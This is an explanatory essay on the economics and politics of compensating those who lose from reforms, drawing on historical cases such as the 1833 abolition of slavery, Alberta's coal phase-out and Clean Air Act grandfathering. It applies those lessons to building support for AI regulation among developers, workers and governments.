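# Compensating the losers of reform, and what it teaches about winning acceptance for AI regulation

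## Who loses from a reform and what they can be offered

Compensating the losers of a reform means giving something of value to the people, firms or governments that it leaves worse off than they would have been without it. Compensation can be money, but it can also be an exemption, a delay or a retraining course. Governments offer it because the losers have a fair claim to it, or because the losers could otherwise stop the reform. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because rules on AI would impose costs on some governments and on the companies that train and release the most advanced models, while AI itself threatens the earnings of workers who may not object to the rules.

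When Britain abolished slavery, it compensated plantation owners, who had the power to block the reform, and gave nothing to the enslaved people, whose claim to compensation was by far the best. Under the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, as the Toronto law professor Michael Trebilcock recounts in *The political economy of policy transitions*, Parliament paid £20 million to plantation owners in the colonies, almost 40 per cent of the British budget at the time. The Act immediately freed only children under six. Everyone else became an "apprentice", with freedom to follow in two stages, in 1838 and 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners were strong in the House of Lords, which had to pass the bill.

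### Why a reform with a net gain can fail

Suppose a country abolishes a rule that protects ten firms. Three million households gain 100 each, or 300 million in total, and the firms lose 10 million each, or 100 million in total, so the country is 200 million better off. But a household that takes a day off work to campaign for the reform probably gives up as much as it would gain, and it would get the 100 anyway if other people did the campaigning. Each firm could spend almost 10 million on stopping the reform and still come out ahead, and ten firms are few enough to coordinate easily.

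Canadian dairy farming fits this pattern closely. Farmers there need a quota, which permits them to produce a set amount of milk, and the country restricts imports. Energy Regulation Quarterly's *Dealing with Losers, the Political Economy of Policy Transitions*, a review of Trebilcock's book on the subject, gives figures from around 2014. The system cost a family about $276 a year, and the total over a decade was $26 billion. With 12,000 dairy farms, that is more than $200,000 per farm per year. The farmers funded their association with $75 million a year, roughly $6,000 a farm. In 2012 a council of Canadian chief executives urged the prime minister to abandon the dairy industry for the sake of trade talks. The association's director wrote to the heads of the banks that their billions in loans to dairy farmers were at risk, and the banks defended the farmers.

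Losses are also often easier to measure than gains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. It cites a study which found that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent. No firm's accounts record the privacy that people gained, so companies lobby against the cost and hardly anyone lobbies for the benefit. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the economist George Stigler's version of the argument to AI policy: voters' interests are diffuse, so large companies can get their own priorities addressed first, and regulation often ends up reflecting the interests of the companies it regulates.

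This tendency has big exceptions. Trebilcock points to privatisation and deregulation from the 1980s onward, and to the growth of environmental and safety rules over the same period, often against concentrated opposition.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Very few reforms qualify. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939. A change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which hurt British landowners and helped people who bought bread. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor considered whether to compensate the landowners "a political question" on which an economist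 had no special standing.

The reform with the ten firms passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the households' gain of 300 million exceeds the firms' loss of 100 million. It fails the Pareto test, because the firms lose. A payment from the households to the firms can make it a Pareto improvement. If the households pay P million, the firms end up with P − 100 and the households with 300 − P, so both sides gain if P is between 100 and 300. A payment below 100 million reduces the firms' loss but does not eliminate it.

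The size of P depends partly on whether the firms can block the reform. If they cannot, the households might pay them 100 out of fairness, or nothing. If they can, they may hold out for 290. Transferring the money also has a cost. If every 1 that reaches the firms costs the households 1.25 in taxes and administration, the largest payment the households can afford to deliver falls from 300 to 240.

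In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) argued that it was unwise to leave compensation hypothetical. Past reforms had usually gone through without compensation, he wrote, so progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" and sound policy had acquired a bad name. He wanted economists to consider each reform together with some measure of compensation, and to count any production lost through that measure before endorsing the reform. He did not think that losers should always be compensated.

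The test can also rank a reform both above and below the status quo. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a reform raises the output of one good and lowers that of another, the gainers may be able to compensate the losers, but once the reform is in place, those who would gain from undoing it may also be able to compensate those who would lose. He proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. The problem disappears if relative prices stay the same, so adding up gains and losses in money is probably a decent guide for a narrow reform. AI may shift wages and prices across the whole economy, so a single figure for its net benefit deserves more suspicion.

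### What a government can offer

Much of the academic literature concerns takings, meaning government acts that seize property, or restrict it so severely that the law requires payment. In *Dealing with Losers* (2014), Trebilcock regards takings as a tiny part of the subject. Fergus Green and Ajay Gambhir's *Strategies and policies for ‘just transitions’ away from fossil fuels* (Climate Policy, 2019) lists help for consumers, companies, workers, communities and whole states, ranging from early-retirement benefits to exemptions from a treaty. Most of the options relevant to winning acceptance fall under five instruments.

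| Instrument | Who receives it | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Owners, firms, workers or local governments | Taxpayers, or the reform's gainers through a special tax | At the start of the reform, or in instalments after it |
| Grandfathering: an exemption for assets, products or people already in place | Those who hold the asset or licence when the rule begins | The public, which gets less of the benefit, and newcomers, who face the full rule | From the first day, until the old asset wears out or the person retires |
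| Phase-in: a delay or gradual tightening for everyone | All who fall under the rule, old and new | The public, which waits for the benefit | Between the passing of the rule and its full force |
| Adjustment assistance: income support, retraining or wage insurance | Workers who lose jobs to an identified cause, such as imports | Taxpayers, sometimes employers | After the job loss, usually for a limited time |
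| Concessions on other matters | Any group whose consent the reform needs | Whoever bears the cost of the concession, often a third party | In the same law or bargain |

Grandfathering and phase-ins may be so common partly because, unlike cash compensation, they don't appear in a budget, where voters can object to them. An extract in Policy Options from Trebilcock's book gives several examples. When a city changes its zoning, existing buildings usually keep their old uses. When a profession raises its entry requirements, people already practising stay in. Stricter fuel-efficiency rules typically combine grandfathering with a phase-in by exempting cars already on the road and giving manufacturers some years to adapt.

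People may also call cash compensation a bribe. An article in Resources, based on work at the think tank Resources for the Future, recommends "linked" compensation, which offsets each harm in kind. A town that accepts a factory might get road improvements for the extra traffic and a public health programme for the pollution. Residents find it easier to judge such a trade than to put a price on their health. If the compensation is hard to resell, fewer people also have a reason to make false claims.

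Trebilcock's main thesis is that reforms that look politically hopeless become feasible when leaders reduce the losses these reforms cause and also appeal to the public's values. He contrasts this with two approaches among economists. Some expose an inefficient policy and expect politicians to be persuaded. Others, in the public choice school, hold that interest groups influence politicians and officials so strongly that little can change.

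A plan for Canadian dairy described in Energy Regulation Quarterly combines several instruments. Canada would sign new trade agreements and at the same time announce a ten-year phase-out of quotas. Farmers who had held quota since the 1970s, about half of the total, would lose it immediately. The rest would be compensated for an audited fall in book value, either at the end of the ten years or when they sold. Two 10 per cent taxes, one on dairy products and one on the extra exports, would pay for this.

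The thesis is plausible, but case studies support it only weakly. We cannot tell from a reform that passed with compensation, such as the Act of 1833, how often similar reforms would have passed with less compensation or none.

### Claims that do not depend on power

Some losers should be compensated even if they could never have stopped the reform, most obviously for reasons of fairness. Resources gives the example of a motorway that brings small benefits to a great many drivers and puts all its costs on one poor neighbourhood. Even if the total benefits exceed the costs, the result may still look indefensible.

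Another ground for compensation is reliance, where people invested because the old rules made it seem safe or because the government wanted them to. Trebilcock's plan therefore treats some dairy farmers differently from others. The original farmers got their quota free, but a farmer who entered in 2009 paid about $28,000 for the right to milk one cow, and abolishing quotas would make that right worthless. A claim based on reliance is weaker if people had warning of the change. The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 let power stations choose how to cut the emissions that cause acid rain. Many could do so by abandoning high-sulphur coal, which put up to 16,000 miners' jobs at risk. Resources reports that many people found the miners' claim less convincing because the debate over acid rain had by then gone on for nearly fifteen years.

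The size of a claim also depends on what one compares the reform with. The main losers in 1990 were the electricity companies and their customers if the alternative was no acid rain policy. But if the alternative was a rule forcing every power station to install equipment for removing sulphur, the companies gained and the miners lost. The choice of comparison will matter for AI too, because a national rule costs a developer money compared with no rules but may save it money compared with a different rule in every state.

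*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) treats compensation as a substitute for insurance that a well-functioning market would have provided. It imagines people who can insure themselves before they know whether they will be innovators or workers. They would all buy cover against a machine that destroys the value of their labour, and after the invention the winners would pay the losers under the contract. Real workers cannot buy such a policy, because it was hard to write a contract about AI before it existed, and now that it does the premium would be very high.

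Hicks leaned the other way. In a footnote he considered the "hard-boiled" view that losers should have allowed for the risk, and judged it probably decisive for inventions, though he warned against applying it to every reform. On that view, a company that loses from a new law has a better claim than a worker who loses to a new machine. Korinek and Stiglitz have the stronger argument, at least for AI. A person who trained as a translator in 1995 could hardly have foreseen large language models, while a company that spends billions on AI during a public argument about regulating it has had plenty of notice. As with insurance, compensation raises the problem of moral hazard for both, because people who expect it may take more risk.

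### Three groups of losers from AI and its regulation

A group with a strong claim and no power to block may deserve compensation, but nobody needs to give it a buyout, a payment in exchange for accepting a reform that it could otherwise stop. Power alone does not settle the matter either, because a group that can block a change may not want to. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, work this out for a monopolist who also runs the government and can keep out a rival's better technology at a cost C. If the monopolist blocks, it stays in power with probability q. If it lets the technology in, it stays with probability s, which is no higher than q. Power brings in taxes worth T, the old technology earns a profit Π, and a tax on the rival could raise at most R. The monopolist blocks when

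(q − s)T + Π − sR > C.

A monopolist that is certain to keep power either way gains by letting in a new technology if taxing it would bring in more than blocking it. It gains by blocking the technology when the change threatens its hold on power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest, while admitting that this is speculative, that fear of losing power helps explain why Britain had 9,797 km of railway in 1850 and the Russian empire had 501 km. People who lose income but have no power, such as the Luddite weavers whom machines put out of work, do not stop the change.

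AI developers lose from regulation through compliance costs, slower releases or a tax. They have no formal veto over a law, but they can lobby or relocate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI firms may shift mobile activities abroad, and that a tax may survive the political process only in a weakened form that protects established firms and passes the cost to smaller companies and users. Before paying for developers' consent, a government should work out how much they could actually weaken or delay a law.

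Before offering a developer compensation, a government should check that the reform would leave the developer worse off. Studies in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found that the GDPR's burden fell disproportionately on smaller firms and that the market for web technology became more concentrated after the law took effect. Under a similar rule, a large developer might gain more from its rivals' troubles than it spends on compliance.

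Workers lose from AI whether or not it is regulated, and a rule that slows AI down could even help them. Compensating workers therefore does not persuade a developer to accept a safety law, nor does exempting a developer help a translator who has lost work. Workers can rarely block AI, although a strong union or a licensed profession can delay its use in particular workplaces, and workers vote. Korinek and Stiglitz expect uncompensated losers to oppose progress and consider this rational. But most of these workers are spread over many occupations, and many do not yet know that they will lose. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers AI and work in 33 parliaments, observes that politics can begin before stable groups of winners and losers exist. A government can restrict some uses of AI at work or give employees more say over them, and so prevent some of the losses it would otherwise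 have to compensate.

AI companies may also be unable to fully compensate the workers that AI replaces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which a monopolist sells AI that replaces some workers and makes others more productive. When firms first adopt it, the monopolist's profit is tiny compared with the wages that the replaced workers lose, so even a 100 per cent tax on that profit would not cover the loss. Such a tax would be enough only once AI has become much more productive. Until then, at least part of the money has to come from the workers who gain.

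Governments can lose revenue if companies move away, access to models or chips if an agreement restricts them, and authority if someone else makes the rules. Their power to block a reform varies more than any other group's. A sovereign state can refuse to sign a treaty. A US state cannot veto preemption, a national law that overrides its own laws on the same subject, though its members of Congress can vote against it. Green and Gambhir's list of what states can receive includes grants from other countries, treaty exemptions and technology transfers. Money can replace lost revenue fairly well, but it is a poor substitute for authority, partly because a government that has given up its authority can no longer enforce the promise to pay, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

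Losers who hold out against a reform risk weakening their claim to compensation. A few years before the 1990 amendments, legislators from the high-sulphur coal regions stopped an acid rain bill that included a sizeable package for miners. Congress later passed acid rain controls anyway, and by then there was much less sympathy for the miners' claim.

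## Why a promise of compensation may not be believed

A reform that would benefit most voters can lose a vote even if no lobby interferes and nobody misunderstands it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) argue in *Resistance to Reform* that this can happen because people often cannot tell beforehand whether they will gain. The obvious remedy is to promise to compensate the losers, but voters may have good reason to doubt that anyone will pay.

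### How a majority can reject a reform that would benefit it

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. It will give 51 of them 5 each and cost the other 49 people 1 each, for a net gain of 206. If everyone knew which group they were in, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. But suppose only 49 of the gainers know who they are, perhaps because they already work in an industry that the reform will expand. The other 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of them expects an average change of

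(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 ≈ −0.76

and votes no, so the reform fails by 51 votes to 49. These voters are not unusually cautious. Fernandez and Rodrik assume that people care only about their average outcome, and that everyone knows a majority would end up better off.

In their own model, a country is deciding whether to cut a tariff. Workers in the protected industry can move to the growing one, but they learn how much the move itself will cost them only after paying for training. In one illustration, 60 per cent of the population works in the protected industry. A third of these workers would gain 0.2 each from the reform and the rest would lose 0.2 each. Counting the people already in the growing industry, 60 per cent of the population would gain. But the reform fails because protected workers don't know beforehand whether they will gain, and on average they expect to lose 0.067.

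Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that most of them come to regret. That mistake tends to be temporary, because a disappointed majority can repeal the reform once people see how they have fared. But when voters reject a good reform, they don't find out how they would have fared, so they keep rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik call this a bias towards the status quo. They see the same pattern in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments there opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. Four cases are limited evidence, but the pattern is hard to explain if business knew from the start who would gain.

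The prospect of repeal can also defeat a reform. Workers who expect the reform to be temporary may not think retraining worthwhile, and may vote against a change they would have accepted as permanent. In a 2004 comment with the same main title, *Resistance to Reform*, Antonio Ciccone replied that reforms may last longer than this suggests, because a reform draws people into the activities that benefit from it, and those people will vote to keep it.

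### What a doubtful promise is worth

Now let the 49 known gainers promise a payment of c to each person who loses, and let q be the probability, in the voters' eyes, that they will honour it. An uncertain voter now expects

(2 × 5 − 49 × 1 + 49 × q × c) / 51,

which reaches zero only when q × c is at least 39/49, or about 0.80. Full compensation means c = 1. It would cost each known gainer just 1 out of a gain of 5, yet it fails if voters put the chance of payment below about 80 per cent.

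The gainers could respond by offering more. A promise of 2 works if voters see at least a 40 per cent chance that it will be kept, and it still leaves each gainer with 3. The most they can offer is 5, which works if voters see at least a 16 per cent chance. But voters probably trust a larger promise less, since the gainers would be more tempted to break it.

The voters' doubts are reasonable because the reform changes who is in the majority. Before the vote, the 51 uncertain people could block the reform. Afterwards, 49 of them have lost and two have gained. The 49 people who owe the compensation would like to stop paying, the 49 losers would like the payments to continue, and the two new gainers have the deciding votes. If those two also owe a share, they and the other 49 gainers form a majority that benefits from breaking the promise. This is an example of time inconsistency, in which a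 promise worth making before a reform is no longer worth keeping afterwards. Fernandez and Rodrik raise the problem briefly at the end of their paper and leave the bargaining to later work.

In the same example, a trial that revealed the two hidden gainers would let the reform pass without compensation, since 51 people would then know that they gain. The losers therefore have bargaining power only while nobody knows who they are, so they should try to secure payment before anyone finds out.

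Jain (2017), in *Worker retraining and transfer payments*, summarises later models in which governments want to be re-elected. A reform that starts well can shift political power so far from the losers that voters expect less redistribution in future, and may then turn against the reform. Voters may also suspect that a government will use the compensation to reward its own supporters, especially if outsiders cannot easily check who lost. But in Jain's model, compensation that people do believe in reduces the incentive to retrain, sometimes so much that the reform loses its majority.

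The losers of a reform can lose their organized influence as well as votes. Gazmararian and Tingley (2022), in *Embedded Liberalism from the Ground Up*, note that coal miners have influence because they work together in an important industry and many belong to a union. Once they have accepted a transition and scattered into other jobs, they can do little to punish a government that stops paying. A new government may also have no attachment to the deal. Unions had demanded assistance for workers hurt by imports in return for accepting freer trade, and President Reagan later cut it. Losers can't count on the public to object, either. Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023), in *Buy-in for Buyouts*, found that the strongest supporters of a reform were also more willing to stop the compensation once the reform had passed.

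### Losers who would also lose power

A promise of money is worth even less to incumbents whose political power the reform would take away. Acemoglu and Robinson compare the landed aristocracies of nineteenth-century Europe, which all stood to lose income from industrialisation. Those in Germany and Britain did not resist industry. The German aristocracy kept its political influence and used it to obtain protection for its agricultural output after the 1870s, so in effect it compensated itself. British landowners had the House of Lords to defend them. The elites who obstructed railways in Russia and Austria-Hungary had no such hold on power. Promising them future payments would have achieved little, because the people who replaced them would have decided whether to pay.

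A large enough payment could make up for the tax revenue that a deposed ruler loses, if somebody could guarantee it. But the guarantee would have to come from whoever takes over, and the old ruler may not believe it. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) narrows the prediction that elites will block change. They rarely do so when they are very secure or already face strong political competition, but they do when competition is limited and the change threatens their position. A threat from abroad can make them less likely to block change. Russia, for example, began to accept industry after its defeat in the Crimean War.

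### What people in fossil-fuel regions expect

*Asking People, Communities, and Companies*, a chapter of Gazmararian and Tingley's book *Uncertain Futures*, covers surveys of the American public, local officials and people in regions that depend on coal, oil and gas. Gazmararian set up booths at county fairs in and around southwest Pennsylvania to reach residents who seldom answer polls. He recruited 249 people there in 2021 and 358 in 2022.

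When asked about a federal promise to invest in their area for ten years, 71 per cent of the national sample were not certain that the investment would continue. That figure includes people who only had doubts as well as those who expected a cut. Fairgoers and local officials were more pessimistic than the general public. Only 11 per cent of the public thought that the federal government had always kept its economic promises to their area, while 38 per cent said it rarely had. An official in a fossil-fuel county in Illinois said that "local folks don't count on anything until it's in hand".

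In another survey, around 70 per cent of respondents expected workers hurt by an economic transition to get little or no government support, whether a new technology or a government policy had caused the job losses. Workers who lose their jobs to AI would therefore probably distrust a promise of help about as much as coal miners do, even though no regulator caused their loss.

Gazmararian and Tingley also tested whether such doubts affect what people will accept. They asked a national sample to imagine a federal pollution rule that would cause layoffs at the main employer in their area, with free retraining and local grants in return. Some respondents read that a future Congress could reverse the aid, others that it could not. The scenarios also varied in how much the two parties supported the aid. Support for the rule rose when the aid was irreversible or had the backing of both parties.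 Overall, 69 per cent supported the rule, even though 60 per cent expected the government to cut the aid. Many evidently supported the rule despite their doubts, perhaps because the layoffs were hypothetical. People about to lose a real job might well be harder to persuade.

### Alberta and Ontario

Alberta made two promises as part of one reform, with very different legal protection. In November 2015 the Canadian province, which got more than half of its electricity from coal, decided to end coal power by 2030. Rachel Notley's New Democratic Party government then signed contracts with the three companies that owned the affected plants. *Workers Perspectives on Alberta's Coal Transition Program* (Labour Education Centre, 2025) puts the total at C$1.36 billion over 14 years, although the government first announced C$1.1 billion. One company, TransAlta, agreed to stop burning coal at three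 plants by the end of 2030 in return for C$37.4 million a year, according to Mining Weekly's *Alberta to pay coal power producers C$1.1bn to transition away from coal*. *The End of Coal*, from the think tank International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), explains that the contracts were also meant to help the policy survive politically.

The contracts contained nothing for workers. After unions campaigned for it, the government set up a separate C$40 million fund, or about C$13,000 for each of the province's roughly 3,100 coal jobs. The fund offered up to 75 per cent of previous earnings for a limited time, tuition vouchers of up to C$12,000 and help with moving costs. IISD reports that the overall policy won the support of organised labour and the power companies, although the public remained divided. Many miners and local mayors still opposed it.

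In spring 2019 Jason Kenney's United Conservative Party won Alberta's provincial election. Many of the coal workers the union leader Roy Milne knew had voted for it. Milne told Dembicki (2019), in *Alberta Created a Way to Help Fossil Fuel Workers*, that approvals of support for coal workers then stopped for several months. People who had applied in the spring began to receive money only in the autumn. The new government said it would keep paying anyone already approved, but it did not say whether the programme would continue. It had also abolished the carbon levy, part of whose revenue was supposed to help coal communities.

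Alberta's last coal plant switched to gas in June 2024. The programme survived, and the Government of Alberta's *Support for Albertans affected by coal phase out* now sets 28 February 2027 as the deadline for new applications and commits the province to paying all approved support. So Alberta delayed the support it had promised workers but did not break its promise, though a delay of several months is serious for someone with a mortgage and no wage. After interviews about what happened to 38 former coal workers, the Labour Education Centre judged the support ambitious but insufficient.

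Meanwhile, the workers' leverage shrank, much as Gazmararian and Tingley would predict. Milne's union branch at the Highvale mine once had 690 members. By the end of 2021, only 34 of them still worked there, and the branch merged with another. Paying the companies may have brought the layoffs forward. Dembicki reports that the payments, along with carbon pricing and cheap gas, encouraged producers to leave coal well before 2030, often by converting their plants to gas. According to the Labour Education Centre, a converted plant needs only a third as many workers.

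Ontario offers only weak evidence about whether workers can rely on promised compensation. All its parties agreed in 2003 to phase out coal, and the province had closed its coal plants by 2014, but that was a promise to carry out the reform, not to compensate workers. The affected unions joined the electricity company in fighting the closures, and because the company was publicly owned, the province had no private plant owners to buy out. Agreement among the parties may well have helped, but the Liberals governed from 2003 to 2018, so the commitment never had to survive a change of governing party, which is what put Alberta's programme in doubt.

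### Ways to make a promise harder to break

An ordinary government decision gives a promise little protection, because the next government can reverse it. President Obama turned to regulation in 2015 to limit carbon emissions from power stations because the Senate had not passed a climate law, and within two years President Trump had begun to dismantle the rule. A law is harder to undo, but a later legislature can still do it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which funded green energy on a large scale, passed without any Republican votes in the Senate. A month later about half the public expected Republicans to try to reverse it, and in July 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of its clean-energy tax credits. *The Problem of Credible Commitment in Congressional Budgeting* (2015) describes a similar weakness in the US budget laws of 1990 and 2011, which both included procedures that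 let later Congresses escape the limits.

**Payment up front** removes the need to trust a later government. In the example with 100 voters, the known gainers could pay each of the 51 uncertain voters about 0.77 before the vote, at a cost of 0.80 each. But the payers would have to trust the recipients, who could take the money and still vote no. Two of the recipients would turn out not to need the money, and the other 49 would still lose 0.23 each. Similarly, a company that has received a lump sum can campaign to reverse the reform, so a government may prefer instalments that it can stop if the company breaks its side of the deal, though these give the company less security.

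**A trust fund** separates the money from the annual budget. For this to work, the government has to put the money in before the reform takes effect. Alberta's carbon levy shows the danger of relying on future revenue from a tax that the next government may abolish. A legislature can also divert money from a fund it controls to other uses. An independent trustee with a legal duty to named beneficiaries would be safer, but nobody can name the beneficiaries, or be sure how much money they will need, while the reform's losers are still unknown.

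**Contracts enforceable in court** suit a few identifiable companies. Scattered workers find it much harder to negotiate them, though a union could sign on their behalf. Depending on the constitution, a legislature may be able to cancel its own contracts by law. The fear of scaring off investors often stops it, and was one reason Alberta compensated the power companies, but laid-off miners cannot threaten to withdraw capital.

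**Treaties** allow foreign governments to object if a promise is broken. They are more useful to a state that is owed compensation than to a worker, who is not a party to the treaty and usually cannot enforce it. At a climate summit in 2021, Canada and 16 other countries pledged to support workers through the move away from fossil fuels, but the pledge did not entitle individual miners to money. Governments can also leave agreements. Gazmararian and Tingley mention Republican candidates in Pennsylvania who promised in 2022 to take their state out of a regional agreement on power-station emissions.

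**Reform in stages** leaves the losers some leverage, because the government still needs their consent to the next stage. It also shows people how they are faring. Reformers in transition economies often let powerful losers keep part of what they had. Horan (2019), in *Compensation strategies to enact new governance frameworks for SDG transformations*, gives the example of China, which freed prices at the margin while protecting the income that various groups received under central planning. Those groups kept an existing benefit instead of having to wait for a new one. But each stage gives opponents another chance to stop the reform. Jain's warning also applies, because success in the early stages may weaken the losers before the later payments are due. And if people expect the reform to stop halfway, fewer will pay to retrain.

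A government can also arrange for the state to lose money if a later government breaks the promise. Gazmararian and Tingley asked people about a scheme in which a state lends workers the money to retrain for jobs in wind and solar energy, and cancels the debt if there are not enough such jobs within five years. A later government that abandoned the industry would lose the money lent. The promise to cancel the debt made respondents more willing to enrol, but it would not stop a government that opposed wind power strongly enough to accept the loss. Gazmararian and Tingley also favour disclosure rules, which they discussed in a Harvard talk reported by Emily Marsh. Such rules make broken promises easier to spot, but somebody still needs the power to punish them.

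### Which promises could outlast a change of government

Compensation is safest when it has already been paid. The next safest forms are a contract with someone who can afford to sue and a fully funded scheme under independent control. A programme that depends on annual budgets and new approvals is much weaker. Backing from both main parties strengthens any of these, and in another of Gazmararian and Tingley's experiments, its absence reduced support for an investment plan more than any other feature did. But Hopkins and Sigler (2024), in *Can Credibility Overcome Elite Polarization?*, a review of *Uncertain Futures*, point out that parties too divided to agree on the reform will probably not agree to protect the compensation either.

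A cheaper improvement would be to approve each worker's entitlement when the law passes, long before the layoff. Alberta's experience suggests this would help, because the new government honoured applications that had already been approved and left the other applicants waiting. Alberta took a small step toward earlier entitlement when it began to issue tuition vouchers to workers whose site was due to close within five years.

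AI developers are much like Alberta's power companies. They are few, they can sign a contract and sue over it, and after accepting a safety law they would still have lobbyists and capital they could move abroad, so a government can make them a fairly believable offer. Workers who may lose their jobs to AI are closer to the 51 uncertain voters, except that they do not vote on the technology. Since nobody can yet say which workers will lose, a contract with each is impractical. A fund that already holds money would protect them better than a programme that a later government has to renew. A US state that accepts preemption in return for federal money should likewise ask for the money in advance.

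## Exempting what already exists

Grandfathering is easier to trust than most other compensation. If a new rule exempts an existing power station, the owner does not have to rely on a promise of future payment, and keeps the exemption unless a later government passes a law or regulation to end it. Much of the cost falls on companies that have not yet built anything and so have little reason to lobby.

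*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "grandfathering" to US voting laws of the Jim Crow era. These laws set high barriers to voting but waived them for anyone whose grandparent had been eligible to vote, which generally meant white people.

Rules that are stricter for newer plants or products are very common in American environmental law. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) considers why. Building pollution controls into a new plant often costs less than adding them to an old one, and it seems unfair to change the rules for people who have already invested. Existing owners can also organise against stricter rules, unlike future owners. In the 1960s, Californian car owners defeated a plan to make them fit emission controls to cars they already had.

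Existing companies may even want a strict rule if it applies only to newcomers. Higher costs for new plants keep competitors out and prices up, so Stavins expects established firms and their trade associations to press for such rules. Environmental groups often support these rules too, seeing them as a sign of progress.

### Why the old plant stays open

Suppose an old power station costs 30 per unit of electricity to run. A replacement would cost 25, including construction. Pollution controls would add 8 to the new plant's cost and 10 to the old one's, where they are harder to fit.

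| Rule | Old plant | New plant | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 25 | New |
| Controls on every plant | 40 | 33 | New |
| Controls on new plants only | 30 | 33 | Old |

The owner keeps the old plant open only because it is exempt, and would replace it if there were no rule or if the rule applied to everyone. If the new plant would have been cleaner even without controls, the air ends up dirtier than it would have been with no rule.

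Tightening the standard can make things worse. If controls added only 4 to the cost of the new plant, it would cost 29 and replace the old one. Once they add more than 5, the old plant keeps running without them.

Stavins reaches the same result with a general model of investment. A machine earns net revenue NR each year, before maintenance, and its maintenance cost C(t) rises with its age t. The owner scraps it at the age T at which

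C(T) = NR.

Companies add new machines until the last one only just earns back its purchase price. If a rule raises that price, companies buy fewer machines until NR has risen enough to cover it. But the exempt machines earn the higher NR too, so their maintenance costs take longer to reach it, and T rises. Any increase in pollution should be temporary, because old machines eventually wear out, but for power stations and buildings that can take decades.

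### The Clean Air Act and old coal plants

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission limits for new power stations but no comparable limits for existing ones. A new plant could meet the limit for sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain, by burning low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a demanding permit process for new plants. It also tightened the sulphur standard so much that large new coal boilers effectively needed a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust. Bialek and colleagues cite official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run.

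Congress expected the exempt plants to close fairly soon. Legislators assumed that a coal plant lasted about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 plants already over 20 years old would shut down in the next 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 per cent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

Old boilers might have lasted that long anyway, for example because coal was cheap. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the exemption in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, the published version of the 2022 working paper. They compared exempt boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review, using a new dataset of state sulphur rules to account for differences in state law. The exemption made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a reduction of 60 per cent. Exempt boilers also ran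 for about 1,150 more hours a year. The extra sulphur dioxide caused damage of up to $2.5 billion a year.

Those figures imply that the exemption cut the yearly chance of retirement from about 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. If both rates stayed constant, 44 out of 100 boilers would still be running after 20 years without the exemption, and 72 with it.

The working paper shows how much this kind of estimate depends on statistical adjustment. Its data covered 1,238 boilers and 542 retirements between 1985 and 2017. In a simple comparison, the exempt boilers ran less and were more likely to have retired, the opposite of the final result, but they were also older and smaller. The effect of the exemption appears only after adjusting for age, size, location, market conditions and other sulphur rules. The approach is reasonable but relies on the model separating the effect of the exemption from that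 of age.

The damage estimate is much less certain than the retirement estimate. In the working paper, the damage estimate was up to $65 billion a year, even though the estimated effect on retirement was smaller, at 1.5 percentage points. The published damage estimate is the better one to use, but such a large change between versions suggests that it is only a rough guide.

### When repairs could end the exemption

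Under the law, an old plant lost its exemption after a "major modification", meaning a physical change that increased emissions. Routine maintenance did not count. The rule was meant to let owners run an old plant until it wore out, but not to let them keep the exemption forever by rebuilding the plant piece by piece.

Companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued for decades over what counted as routine. Court documents cited by Bialek and colleagues describe plants owned by Duke Energy that had decayed so badly by the late 1980s that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, the company replaced or redesigned parts of them rather than scrapping them, spending several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

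In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. The industry replied that the government was redefining ordinary repairs as major modifications. The National Coal Council called New Source Review "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units". If the council was right, owners were letting plants decay to avoid triggering the rule and losing their exemption.

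Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) tested this complaint in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*. They found that tougher enforcement reduced capital investment at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions.

An earlier draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006), compares coal plants without scrubbers to plants that already had them and so faced little risk from New Source Review. In one version of the analysis, capital spending at the plants without scrubbers fell by 6.1 per cent relative to the others between 1998 and 2002. Several other versions showed no statistically significant change. Spending on operations and maintenance did not clearly fall either. The fuel efficiency estimates were precise enough to rule out even a 1 per cent deterioration.

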